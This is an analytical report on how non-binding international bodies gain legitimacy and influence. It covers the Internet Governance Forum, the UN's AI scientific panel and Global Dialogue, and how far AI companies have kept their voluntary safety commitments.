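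For *Communication about Authority and Purpose*, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023) surveyed about 2,000 people in Germany and about 2,000 in the United States in May 2019. They showed each person four pairs of imaginary organisations, varying several qualities at random at the same time, and asked them to rate their confidence in each organisation from 1 to 9. The first four changes in the table correspond roughly to the grounds that Scharpf and Schmidt described.

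| Change in the description | Ground | Effect in the US | Effect in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens have a say, instead of only powerful countries | Input | +0.55 | +0.63 |
| Information about decisions is public, not confidential | Throughput | +0.46 | +0.46 |
| It solves most important problems, not just a few | Output | +0.29 | +0.39 |
| It benefits all countries equally, not some more than others | Output | +0.32 | +0.37 |
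| It has extensive power over members, not limited power | None | −0.22 | −0.18 |

The last row suggests that the public expects slightly more from powerful bodies. If the effects add up, an open organisation with extensive power would inspire more confidence than a secretive one with limited power. Increasing an organisation's power from "limited" to "some" made no difference. Dellmuth and Tallberg mention an earlier experiment on climate governance in which even majority voting and automatic enforcement had no average effect on legitimacy. Neither experiment directly tests advice against commands, since none of the organisations in the 2019 experiment lacked power altogether.

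Participation has a larger effect than problem-solving, but this doesn't prove that people care more about having a say than about results, because the comparison depends on the wording. "Only the powerful countries have a say" sounds scandalous, while solving "few important problems" sounds only disappointing. An organisation described as solving no problems might have seemed less legitimate.

### Public preferences about AI institutions

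In December 2025 Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg ran a similar experiment on AI with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*). The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international.

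People chose a proposal 12 percentage points more often when it put safety ahead of innovation. The preferences for governments over companies and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large, and both preferences varied by country. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules. People in China preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference, so support for international rules was weakest in the two countries whose participation matters most. Support for international rules was strongest when they covered military AI.

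Other American surveys suggest that people's answers depend heavily on the question. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Americans chose among six kinds of organisation to oversee AI, including their own government, a private company and no oversight. They favoured multinational and public-private partnerships, even though they rated American dominance in AI as very important. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that Americans' support for international coordination on very capable AI drops sharply when the question makes clear that it would mean giving up some control. A body that only issued recommendations might keep more of that support because it would take away less control, but Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment cannot confirm this because it did not compare binding rules with voluntary ones.

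### Whether perceived legitimacy causes compliance

A body that cannot impose penalties benefits from people's confidence mainly if that confidence leads them to follow its recommendations. Many scholars assume that it does. Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk (2024) call this "folk wisdom" in *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?* They say that researchers have established a link between legitimacy and compliance within countries but have not studied it systematically for international organisations. The domestic evidence may not apply to a body without penalties, because domestic authorities such as the police can also punish people who don't comply.

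Psychologists have suggested three reasons why a fair procedure might make people comply. People who had a say may feel partly responsible for the decision. Equal treatment may make people feel like respected members of a group. And when people can't judge the decision itself, they may take a fair procedure as a sign that they can trust whoever made it. This third reason is close to Zürn's account of reflexive authority.

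Tokhi and colleagues tested this idea on more than 900 officials from 35 international organisations. *Why Do States Comply With International Institutions?*, another account of the experiment, describes how they varied four features of an organisation and asked the officials how far each of the 16 combinations would lead states to comply. The organisation could rely only on its own experts or also consult outside ones, and could trust states' reports about themselves or collect its own evidence. It could punish violations materially or only by damaging a state's reputation. Its decision-making could include all members fairly or favour powerful ones.

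Officials expected more compliance when decision-making was fair and when penalties were material. Outside experts and closer monitoring, by themselves, made no clear difference to these expectations. So officials thought both legitimacy and coercion work, which gives some support to bodies that govern without penalties, but also to people who want those bodies to have the power to impose them.

This is a study of officials' beliefs, and states might behave differently. Tokhi and colleagues argue that officials are impartial and know from experience how states behave. But people who have spent their careers in international organisations may like to think that fair procedures matter. Fairness could also increase compliance for reasons other than legitimacy. A procedure that includes weak states will probably produce rules that suit them better, and they may then follow those rules out of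 self-interest.

Causation could also run from compliance to legitimacy. Networks may adopt the IETF's core protocols because everyone else uses them, and engineers may then think well of the IETF because the protocols work. Its score of 3.14 would then reflect past adoption and be weak evidence of whether engineers will follow its next recommendation.

Researchers can already measure which networks sign their routes and filter forged packets. They could also ask the operators of those networks how much confidence they have in the IETF or their registry, and then track what the operators do over several years. If confidence matters, operators who lose it should adopt new recommendations more slowly than similar operators who keep it, especially where adoption mostly benefits others. AFRINIC's troubles are hard to use as a test. They have presumably damaged confidence in one registry and not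 the other four, but they also disrupted that registry's work, so slower signing in Africa could have a more practical cause.

Losing legitimacy may not always weaken a body. For *Global Legitimacy Crises*, Sommerer, Agné and colleagues studied 32 international organisations over three decades. They found that only some had been through a legitimacy crisis, and argue that a crisis can have good consequences as well as bad. For instance, a public attack might prompt a body's supporters to defend it or its members to reform it.

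### Different audiences

A body can also be legitimate to some of the people it needs and not to others. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, argues that what counts as legitimate depends partly on which communities have to accept an institution's authority. The ICANN survey does not necessarily contradict this, even though engineers, officials, companies and campaigners gave ICANN similar scores, because people can give similar scores for different reasons. An engineer might give ICANN a 2 because the root works but the meetings are tedious, while an official might give it a 2 because it consults governments but can overrule them.

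Some evidence suggests that the general public and better-placed people want different things. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others did, and more on having governments in charge. In the 2017 to 2019 survey of leaders, government officials had more confidence in ICANN (1.78) than civil society did (1.47). But engineers, governments and the public did not judge the same features of the same body in any of these studies, so the studies don't show that the three groups value different features.

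An international body that tested AI models would soon face this problem. Developers would probably want it to keep their secrets, and governments might want it to keep quiet about dangerous capabilities. Judging by the experiment in Germany and the United States, the public would have more confidence in it if it published its information. The body might satisfy all three by publishing its methods and verdicts but withholding technical details, provided outside experts could check some of the withheld material and say whether the verdicts were sound.

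## How the Internet Governance Forum has fared without power

Unlike the IETF, the IGF does not produce protocols that networks need. It holds meetings and publishes summaries of them, and governments and companies can ignore it without being penalized or losing compatibility with other networks. The IGF is therefore the clearest test of what a body can achieve merely by convening people.

### The dispute behind the forum

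Governments set up the IGF after failing to agree on who should control the internet's names and addresses. When their summit on the information society opened in Geneva in 2003, the United States oversaw ICANN and the root, and China, Brazil and other developing countries objected to this. The UN Secretary-General asked a working group of 40 people for ideas, and in 2005 the group proposed four models, one of which would have given the American role to a council of governments. The United States said it would keep its role.

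The negotiators agreed on a compromise, the Tunis Agenda, in Tunis that November. It left ICANN as it was but gave the objectors two concessions. One was a forum where anyone could discuss how the internet should be run. The other was a promise of "enhanced cooperation", under which governments would deal with international internet policy on an equal footing. The Internet Governance Project, a group co-founded by the scholar Milton Mueller, argues that the agreement concealed a conflict without resolving it. Some governments wanted states to be in charge, while others wanted to leave governance to the companies, engineers and campaigners already involved in it.

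The promise of a forum may have helped the United States keep its oversight of ICANN for another eleven years, because governments that objected now had somewhere to take their complaints.

### A broad mandate without powers

Paragraph 72 of the Tunis Agenda gives the IGF twelve tasks. The forum can discuss almost any public policy question about the internet, including the management of names and addresses. It can connect organisations with overlapping interests, spread good practice and help people from developing countries take part. It can also identify emerging issues and, "where appropriate, make recommendations".

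Paragraph 77 gives the forum no oversight function and bars it from replacing existing organisations or getting involved in the internet's technical and day-to-day operations. Nothing the forum produces is binding. ICANN therefore had little to fear from taking part.

The IGF has been reluctant to use even its power to recommend. In *Beyond permanence*, Cassa and Esterhuysen (2026) describe a webinar that April at which participants disagreed about whether the IGF should make recommendations. Jordan Carter, from the organisation that runs Australia's .au suffix, suggested trying them on one or two topics a year. Craig Stanley-Adamson, a British official, wanted clearer outcomes but no formal recommendations.

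### How the forum works

The IGF's main event is an annual meeting, held in a different country each time and organised by a small secretariat in the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. A Multistakeholder Advisory Group plans the programme, choosing among session proposals that anyone can submit. The Secretary-General appoints the group's members from governments, companies, civil society and the technical community. "Multistakeholder" means open to all of these together.

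Other groups work throughout the year. For 2026, the advisory group reviewed more than 60 proposals and approved four "policy networks" on AI, cybersecurity, digital inclusion and open digital infrastructure, according to CADE's *IGF MAG approves four Policy Networks for 2026*. Participants can also form "dynamic coalitions" on subjects that interest them.

More than 180 national, regional and youth forums follow the IGF's model but run themselves. *Global commitments, local action* (Masango and Chan, 2026) gives examples of how they work with the United Nations Development Programme, which hosts the forum in Barbados and has helped pay for the one in The Gambia. Chengetai Masango heads the IGF's secretariat.

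The Internet Governance Forum has always been short of money. Donors have paid for its secretariat through a trust fund outside the regular UN budget, as BTW Media's *The IGF funding ledger and the shape of the programme* explains. Local forums depend on much smaller sums. IGFSA, an association that supports them, approved $2,000 for Ghana's forum and $3,000 for East Africa's.

The annual meeting's main written product is a set of "Messages". Cassa and Esterhuysen say that staff compile these overnight from extracts sent in by workshop organisers, and that this process is inadequate. A minister who consulted the Messages would be reading a hurried selection of points rather than a position that participants had debated and agreed.

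### What each renewal had to justify

Until 2025 the IGF always had an end date, and its supporters had to persuade governments to extend it.

| General Assembly decision | New term | What supporters had to show |
|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | Five years | That discussions which settled nothing were still useful |
| December 2015 | Ten years | That the forum was improving its methods and attracting more people from developing countries |
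| December 2025 | Permanent | That it deserved stable funding, and that governments did not need a separate forum of their own |

Before the first renewal, the Secretary-General had to consult the forum's participants, who were likely to favour renewal. China said in 2009 that it saw no need for an extension without reform. The Assembly renewed the forum but asked for improvements. In 2012 a UN working group proposed that each meeting address specific policy questions and record where opinions converged and diverged. The Assembly called for faster progress on these proposals when it renewed the forum in 2015. Cassa and Esterhuysen were still complaining about the forum's written output more than ten years later.

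The third decision came out of WSIS+20, the UN's twenty-year review of the original summit. Afnic, which runs France's .fr suffix, reports that a compromise fourth draft drew objections a few days before the deadline and the president of the UN General Assembly had to intervene. On 17 December 2025 the Assembly adopted the final text by consensus and made the IGF "a permanent forum of the United Nations".

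### Whether permanence removes a useful test

Before the IGF became permanent, an unhappy government could hold up its renewal and demand changes in return. Now the forum continues unless governments agree to abolish it, so its supporters no longer have to win support for renewing it every few years.

Many of the forum's supporters are relieved that it no longer depends on periodic renewal. The Social Web Foundation's *Shaping What Comes Next* (2026) welcomes the chance to stop proving that dialogue matters and start showing what it can deliver. That hope is reasonable, since a secretariat that might close in two years will struggle to hire good staff or plan ahead. But a body with no power depends on people thinking it worthwhile, and the need for renewal made supporters explain why the forum was.

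The renewals were a fairly easy test, though. The forum was renewed in 2010 and 2015 with much the same weaknesses, and renewing it cost most governments nothing because donors paid for it. A harder test was whether governments would pay for it themselves. In an email to other participants, the consultant Nick Ashton-Hart (2025) wrote that governments had not put the IGF into the UN budget because too many of them saw too little value in attending. He added that some also found the forum got in the way of their plans to control the internet.

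The Assembly now wants stable funding and has invited the Secretary-General to propose how to provide it. This would protect the secretariat from donors who threaten to withdraw money because they dislike a reform, but also from those who have good reason to think the forum is wasting their money. Stanley-Adamson defended voluntary contributions as part of the IGF's past success.

The IGF must still report every year to a UN commission on its progress in improving its methods and broadening participation. The Assembly will also review the results of the whole summit in 2035, according to IISD, a think tank. A poor report or review will not automatically close the forum.

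### Attendance, agenda-setting and effect

The IGF is good at attracting people. According to the IGF, more than 9,000 people took part in its 2025 meeting in Norway, which had over 260 sessions. The schedule for its Nairobi meeting, from 14 to 18 December, has 359 sessions in 14 rooms (IGF, 2026), so somebody who sat in one room all week would see roughly 7 per cent of the programme. High attendance shows that people find the event useful, perhaps for learning, meeting colleagues or promoting their own work.

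The forum has also influenced what people discuss. Its first meeting, in Athens in 2006, left the control of names and addresses off the list of main themes, although this was the issue that had divided the summit. The issue became a main theme by the second meeting, in Rio de Janeiro, where critics of the American role could question ICANN's staff in public. The United States eventually gave up that role, but it also faced pressure from outside the forum, so it is hard to say how much the IGF contributed.

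Net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, is an easier case to trace. In 2013 IGF participants formed a net neutrality coalition and drafted model rules. Luca Belli, who led the work, included the rules in a report for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that then had 47 member states. The Council's ministers adopted a recommendation on net neutrality in January 2016.

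The coalition's ideas therefore reached people who were making a decision, but probably changed little. The Council of Europe had already declared its support for net neutrality in 2010, its recommendation was not binding, and the European Union had adopted binding rules less than two months earlier.

Italy's Declaration of Internet Rights has a similar history. A coalition for an internet bill of rights formed at the Athens meeting, and the Italian jurist Stefano Rodotà was among the idea's best-known advocates. In 2015 a commission of Italy's lower house, led by Rodotà, published the declaration, which also has no legal force. Rodotà had wanted such a document before the IGF existed, so the forum may have supplied allies and publicity more than the idea itself.

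The forum's most visible effect may be the spread of its format. People have set up more than 180 local versions with little money and without being ordered to. But this doesn't show that the local forums have changed any policies.

People close to the IGF doubt that its work has much influence outside the forum. Wout de Natris, who works with one of its coalitions, told the April webinar that the year-round groups produce documents that few people know about and that rarely influence policy. David Souter, the webinar's keynote speaker, asked how much the forum affects thinking at the World Bank, the World Trade Organization or the boards of large technology companies.

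Individual cases cannot show how much influence the IGF has. Failed proposals are easy to forget, which makes a few successes look typical. On the other hand, a minister may pick up an idea in conversation and never mention where it came from. Attendance is much easier to measure than influence, and the UN was still looking for better measures in 2026. According to the IGF (2026), one purpose of an expert meeting that April was to develop "meaningful metrics and indicators to measure progress".

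A convincing study of the IGF's influence would select outputs before anyone knew whether they had succeeded, identify the body each was meant to influence, and compare that body's drafts from before and after. Carter has suggested a suitable subject, a session that would set out the options for social media age limits and feed them into a particular policy process. If the governments involved then adopted an option that none of them had considered before, that would be good evidence that the forum had an effect.

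### Whether powerlessness helps

Defenders of the IGF think it attracts rivals because it cannot bind them. Diplomats there don't have to worry about every word as they would in treaty negotiations, because nothing they say commits their governments. An IGF meeting cannot divide states as the ITU's Dubai treaty did, because there is nothing to sign. *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* (Rosas, 2025) calls the IGF the "most open and inclusive forum in the history of the United Nations". Rosas works for the Internet Society, which campaigned for the permanent mandate.

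A forum without power can still restrict discussion. At the 2009 meeting in Egypt, UN staff removed a poster for a book about online censorship because the poster mentioned China's "Great Firewall". The forum could not have forced China to do anything, but its hosts still worried about offending a member state.

Some people can also take part in the IGF more easily than others. A village network in Bolivia may not be able to spare anyone for a week in Nairobi, whereas a large company can send a team. Remote participation helps, but it gives people less access to the conversations between sessions. The Assembly's text says that people from developing countries need more effective ways to participate. Even the expert meeting on the forum's future was by invitation only, with limited money for travel. Participants could repeat what they heard but not say who had said it.

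A more serious criticism is that the forum can lend respectability to decisions that others have already made. The network engineer Amin Dayekh calls this "procedural laundering" in CircleID's *Why the IGF Now Sits at the Fault Line*. For example, a government could draft an internet law in private, present it at an IGF session, and tell its parliament that it had consulted the world's experts. Dayekh thinks the forum's permanence increases this danger, because summaries from a standing UN body carry more weight even if the body has no power to endorse anything.

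This criticism partly conflicts with the complaint that nobody outside the forum pays attention to it, because a government gains little by citing a meeting its audience has never heard of. Both complaints could still be partly true, since a parliament that knows nothing about the IGF might be impressed by the words "United Nations". Dayekh gives no specific case, so the danger is plausible but unproven. The forum could reduce it by publishing disagreements prominently, as the 2012 working group recommended.

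### Whether the UN has absorbed the forum

The Internet Governance Project also wanted a permanent IGF, but outside the UN. In June 2025 it proposed ending the whole summit process, partly so that the forum could become an independent institution like ICANN or the address registries. The project argues that the UN has instead made the IGF an official function of its bureaucracy. It points out that the Assembly's text revives "enhanced cooperation" and does not directly recognise that companies, engineers and others already make policy for domain names and routing.

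"Swallowed" somewhat exaggerates the change, because the UN already convened the forum, appointed its advisory group and housed its secretariat. The changes are that the forum is now permanent and may receive money from a budget that governments control. An independent forum would still have needed funding, most likely from technology companies, ICANN and a few rich countries, and governments that distrust those funders might have stopped attending.

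The project does not predict how this will end. More governments may now take part, and large companies may follow to meet their officials. The multistakeholder approach could then spread within the UN, or the forum could gradually adopt the UN's habits and become more like other meetings of states.

### The dispute over a governmental segment

The old disagreement about the role of states returned during the 2025 review. The Internet Governance Project reports that some members of the G77, a large group of developing countries that often negotiates alongside China, wanted a separate forum for governments only. According to Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025), some of them felt that governments and companies in richer countries increasingly made the decisions that affected them. Enhanced cooperation had not given them the equal role they expected, and a UN working group on it met from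 2016 to 2018 without achieving anything substantial.

The negotiators moved towards a segment for governments within the IGF. Supporters thought it would encourage governments to talk to each other about digital policy. Opponents feared it would weaken the forum's main principle, that governments take part alongside everyone else. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* notes that the IGF already has a track for parliamentarians, which makes a track for another group seem less radical. But parliamentarians do not usually negotiate for their countries, whereas government officials who meet separately could agree on a position before anyone else can comment.

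A draft dated 13 December, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), proposed "a segment aimed at facilitating dialogue amongst governments", which would be open to others. The final version, a compromise, drops the word "segment" and calls for "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". This gives other stakeholders a firmer claim to take part, but the text doesn't specify whether or when they can speak, or whether governments may first meet alone.

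The people planning the Nairobi meeting had to answer those questions. At the April webinar, Stanley-Adamson warned against creating a silo for governments. The Swiss official Isabelle Lois thought a dedicated space could help governments unfamiliar with the IGF, as long as it did not become a negotiation between states. The April expert meeting recommended adapting existing parts of the programme to involve governments more.

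In June, six months before the meeting, the advisory group strongly supported holding a "Government Dialogue" that would remain fully within the multistakeholder model, according to a summary by the IGF (2026). Members had not yet agreed on its purpose, but they stressed that it needed clear objectives and should not duplicate the ministerial sessions the forum already holds.

The Internet Governance Project thinks the compromise could work well if governments bring their positions to the other participants for discussion. Nairobi will provide the first evidence of whether they do. If officials read prepared statements and leave, the dialogue will have added little to the existing ministerial sessions. It would be more encouraging if a government revised a proposal after an engineer explained why it would not work.

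## What non-binding AI bodies and promises have achieved

The IGF has met for twenty years, and its influence is still hard to measure. Non-binding arrangements for AI are much newer, so there is more evidence about who takes part in them than about what they change. The table covers the main ones.

| Arrangement | Who is asked to defer | What deferring costs | Who checks | What follows a refusal |
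|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Governments, on questions of fact | Little, unless a finding is inconvenient | Other scientists | Nothing |
| UN Global Dialogue | Nobody yet | Time and travel | Nobody | Nothing |
| Companies' safety promises | AI developers | Little to publish a policy, perhaps a great deal to hold back a model | Researchers, mostly from public documents | Bad publicity |
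| Hiroshima reports | AI developers | Staff time | Anyone who reads them | Nothing |
| The robots.txt file | Companies that collect web pages | Useful data | Site owners, from their server logs | Blocking, and sometimes a lawsuit |

### A scientific panel without recommendations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to discuss how to respond. Neither can give orders, and the panel does not give policy advice. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel's job is to document where scientists agree and disagree while staying "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

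The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General drew up a shortlist and member states made the appointments. The United States and China have two members each, and Iran and Israel have one each. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it.

Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for 134 developing countries, describes the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted a loose channel through which governments could guide the panel, and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any such channel. Governments could not agree on the panel's working methods, so the resolution left them vague, but the panel says it had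 full discretion over what went into its first report.

Governments approve the climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line, and each cycle of reports takes six or seven years. The approval process lets a government weaken a finding, but it also makes it awkward for that government to disown the summary later. The AI panel reports every year without this approval, so a government can truthfully say it never accepted a conclusion it dislikes.

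Speed is probably worth that sacrifice, because a report that took six years would describe systems nobody used any more. The panel cites an estimate that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks will be 2.7 to 5.7 times as long in May 2027, when the next annual report is due, as they were in July 2026, when the first came out.

Independence from companies is harder to secure. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that the panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of their donations, and that it has published no declarations of its members' interests. Governments had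 also wanted to keep the panel separate from the UN's digital technologies office, which has its own policy agenda, but Tucker and colleagues report that the panel's secretariat is based there.

The critics accept that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel. Their more serious objection is that the panel's mandate is to record disagreement, but its report mostly presents a "broad consensus" and notes that no member has to endorse every point. A minister who reads the report cannot tell whether half the panel doubted a finding. The critics also object that the report pays too much attention to catastrophic risks and too little to the harms of existing systems. This objection is less convincing for the summary, which gives deepfakes, mental health and online abuse about as much space as future catastrophes.

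The panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Their governments must take somebody else's word for what the models can do, and Zürn expects critical deference in that situation. The panel also found that dozens of instruments for governing AI exist but that their effectiveness is rarely measured. It plans a separate brief on the subject.

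Its chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. But it is hard to stay silent on policy. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio says that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Most readers would take that as a reason for caution, even though Bengio leaves governments to decide what kind.

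### The first Global Dialogue

The panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. The United Nations' *FAQ* gives lower figures of over 3,000 people and 163 national delegations, including six heads of state or government and more than 60 ministers.

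Like the IGF, the Dialogue gives governments nothing to sign. It ends with a summary by its two chairs. The UN says it chose this design so that every country could take part without the constraints of a negotiation. In 2026 the chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, and their 18-page summary came out on 8 September.

UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which the chairs saw views converging: AI holds great promise if countries build the capacity to use it and weigh its risks; gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit; human rights, especially children's, matter at every stage; and nobody can govern AI alone, so the UN offers a distinctive place to work together. Few governments would dispute the first three, and the fourth is partly a case for holding more Dialogues. Most of what a government would need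 to decide is still unsettled, since the chairs also wrote that views differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

The consultations before the meeting drew 1,532 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

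### What governments said

The United States took part in the February 2026 summit in New Delhi but did not endorse the idea behind it. Michael Kratsios told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents this rejection as part of pursuing "real AI sovereignty". In June, a State Department official also opposed global standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

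A White House adviser, rather than a minister, spoke for the United States in Geneva. Richardson (2026), who attended, summarises the speech in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* as a call for governments to adopt AI, support its development and treat industry as a full partner, since companies often understand the technology better than governments do.

China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. In remarks published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”*, 2026), the ambassador asks for a focus on capacity-building and defines digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose its AI products without having to take sides. A country that buys Chinese models despite American objections would be exercising that right.

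The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) puts more weight on evidence and human rights. The EU warned of a race to the bottom and said the panel must work free of outside pressure. It would judge the Dialogue by the clarity it brought and by whether participants showed they were willing to keep working together.

The Group of 77 (2026), speaking for developing countries and China, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It described the UN as the most legitimate forum for cooperation and wanted member states to remain at the centre. It asked for lasting support for institutions and universities, paid for by voluntary funding. It said success would depend on whether more developing countries gained access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing and technology, not on the number of meetings. This is a better test than the EU's because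 it is possible to count the countries that gain access.

The EU and the G77 both praised the panel, but each used its report to support a position it already held. The G77 said the report confirmed concerns that developing countries had already raised, and the EU said it showed why policy needs evidence. This is weak evidence of deference, since people readily accept an expert who agrees with them. Stronger evidence would be the United States accepting a finding about the dangers of its companies' models, or the G77 accepting one that made safety look more urgent than access.

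### How deep the division over human rights goes

EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of the G77, Türkiye or Japan, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly said that AI should rest on international human rights law. It concluded that a rights-based approach divides countries.

The statements don't quite show this, because a speaker can leave something out of a short speech without opposing it. Uruguay delivered the G77's statement, which doesn't mention human rights, but mentioned them in its own. The ministers of Mozambique and Somalia, both G77 members, also mentioned human rights, according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The omission may have more to do with what over 130 countries can agree to say than with what each of them thinks.

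Some disagreements on other subjects were practical. Malawi's minister complained that poorer countries must meet the same standards as rich ones without the scale to do so, and so must take unacceptable risks or fall behind. The Dutch minister wanted national rules that work together and rest on common international standards, rather than "one rulebook for the world". A shared standard that was cheap to meet might satisfy both countries, but nobody in Geneva had the job of drafting one.

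### What universality adds and what it costs

Almost any government can attend the Dialogue, including many that build no advanced AI but will live with its effects. These governments have had little say at the G7, whose members are rich. After the meeting, some experts at a discussion organised by Tanner and colleagues called the Dialogue the first real opportunity for governments in the global South to shape the direction of AI governance, while others found the talks abstract.

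Joris de Mooij argues in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, that the UN forum's inclusiveness makes it legitimate but also makes it harder for members to agree on anything substantial.

A text becomes harder to agree on as more governments have to accept it. If each government had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a given sentence, independently of the others, all seven members of the G7 would accept it 93 per cent of the time, but all 193 members of the UN would do so only 14 per cent of the time. In practice, governments negotiate in blocs, which makes agreement easier. They can also soften a sentence until nobody objects, which is how texts end up with so little substance. Time also runs short when everyone may speak. The chairs in Geneva had to close the session for governments before everyone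 on the list had spoken, and apologised to those left out.

China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, are meanwhile building their own groups. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in July to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and that 24 had signed the non-binding American Pax Silica declaration on supply chains. Experts at their discussion noted that China's organisation had no Western members and questioned what Pax Silica had to offer. Neither group represents the other's members, so the UN remains one of the few forums that both powers attend, though neither needs it to get what it wants from its own partners.

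### What will happen in New York

The UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Their task is harder than their predecessors'. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), they must hold consultations among governments to "agree on common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". These will feed into the UN's September 2027 review of its wider digital agreements.

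The first Dialogue's summary needed nobody's approval, but governments can argue over an agreed text even if it has no legal force. If they agree, the text will be better evidence of their commitment than the summary was. The Dialogue's future is also uncertain. The UN describes it as an annual event, but experts at Tanner and colleagues' discussion pointed out that its present mandate covers only one more meeting.

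So far the UN has mostly activities to report, rather than results. In Geneva, the Secretary-General announced a pledge on child safety and a network for capacity-building, and the UN collected more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives on a website. Organisations submitted these voluntarily, and some would surely have gone ahead without the Dialogue, so only the rest can count as effects of the meeting.

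The panel has perhaps had a small effect on the agenda. Experts at the same discussion thought its report had widened the UN's conversation from capacity-building to include safety and security, and had helped different forums agree on a similar list of risks. This is the third kind of influence, shaping what others decide, but nobody has yet identified a decision that changed as a result.

### Promises made at the Seoul summit

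Unlike either UN body, companies can hold back a dangerous model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. Each framework was to set the threshold at which a risk would be intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that threshold.

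The twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments were to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By late 2025, twelve had published one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so before the Seoul summit, so the commitments can account for at most nine of the twelve.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it assigns responsibility. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best practice from every other framework would have reached only 52 per cent. Hardly any company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would accept or specified the capabilities at which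 it would pause development.

These scores measure the quality of the frameworks more than whether companies kept their promises. No company had promised to meet all 65 criteria, so a framework could score badly and still meet the literal terms of the Seoul commitments. A company could also write an excellent framework and then fail to follow it.

A study of an earlier set of promises comes closer to measuring compliance. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing their models before release and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke each commitment into specific actions and looked for public evidence of them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the files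 that contain a trained model, the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that a company protected its weights, not that the weights were unprotected. Companies have a good reason to keep security details private, because publishing them could help attackers. The score is still worrying for anyone who relies on these promises, because outsiders cannot tell a careful company that keeps quiet from a careless one.

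Companies can most easily keep promises that require little of them. Google released a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the document describing its safety tests until about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them and faced no further consequences. If a company can publish a safety document late while competing to release a model, it may find withholding the model much harder than publishing on time.

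Some companies' policies let them change their safeguards in response to what rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI added to its policy that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. This is sensible if the rival's system has already created the danger, but it makes a developer's promise depend on its confidence in other developers, as in Stein's assurance game. A published framework gives little assurance unless somebody can inspect what the company does.

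Some outside checking has begun. Tanner and colleagues report that a US government centre has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. But the experts at Tanner and colleagues' discussion said outsiders still know little about how companies manage risks internally.

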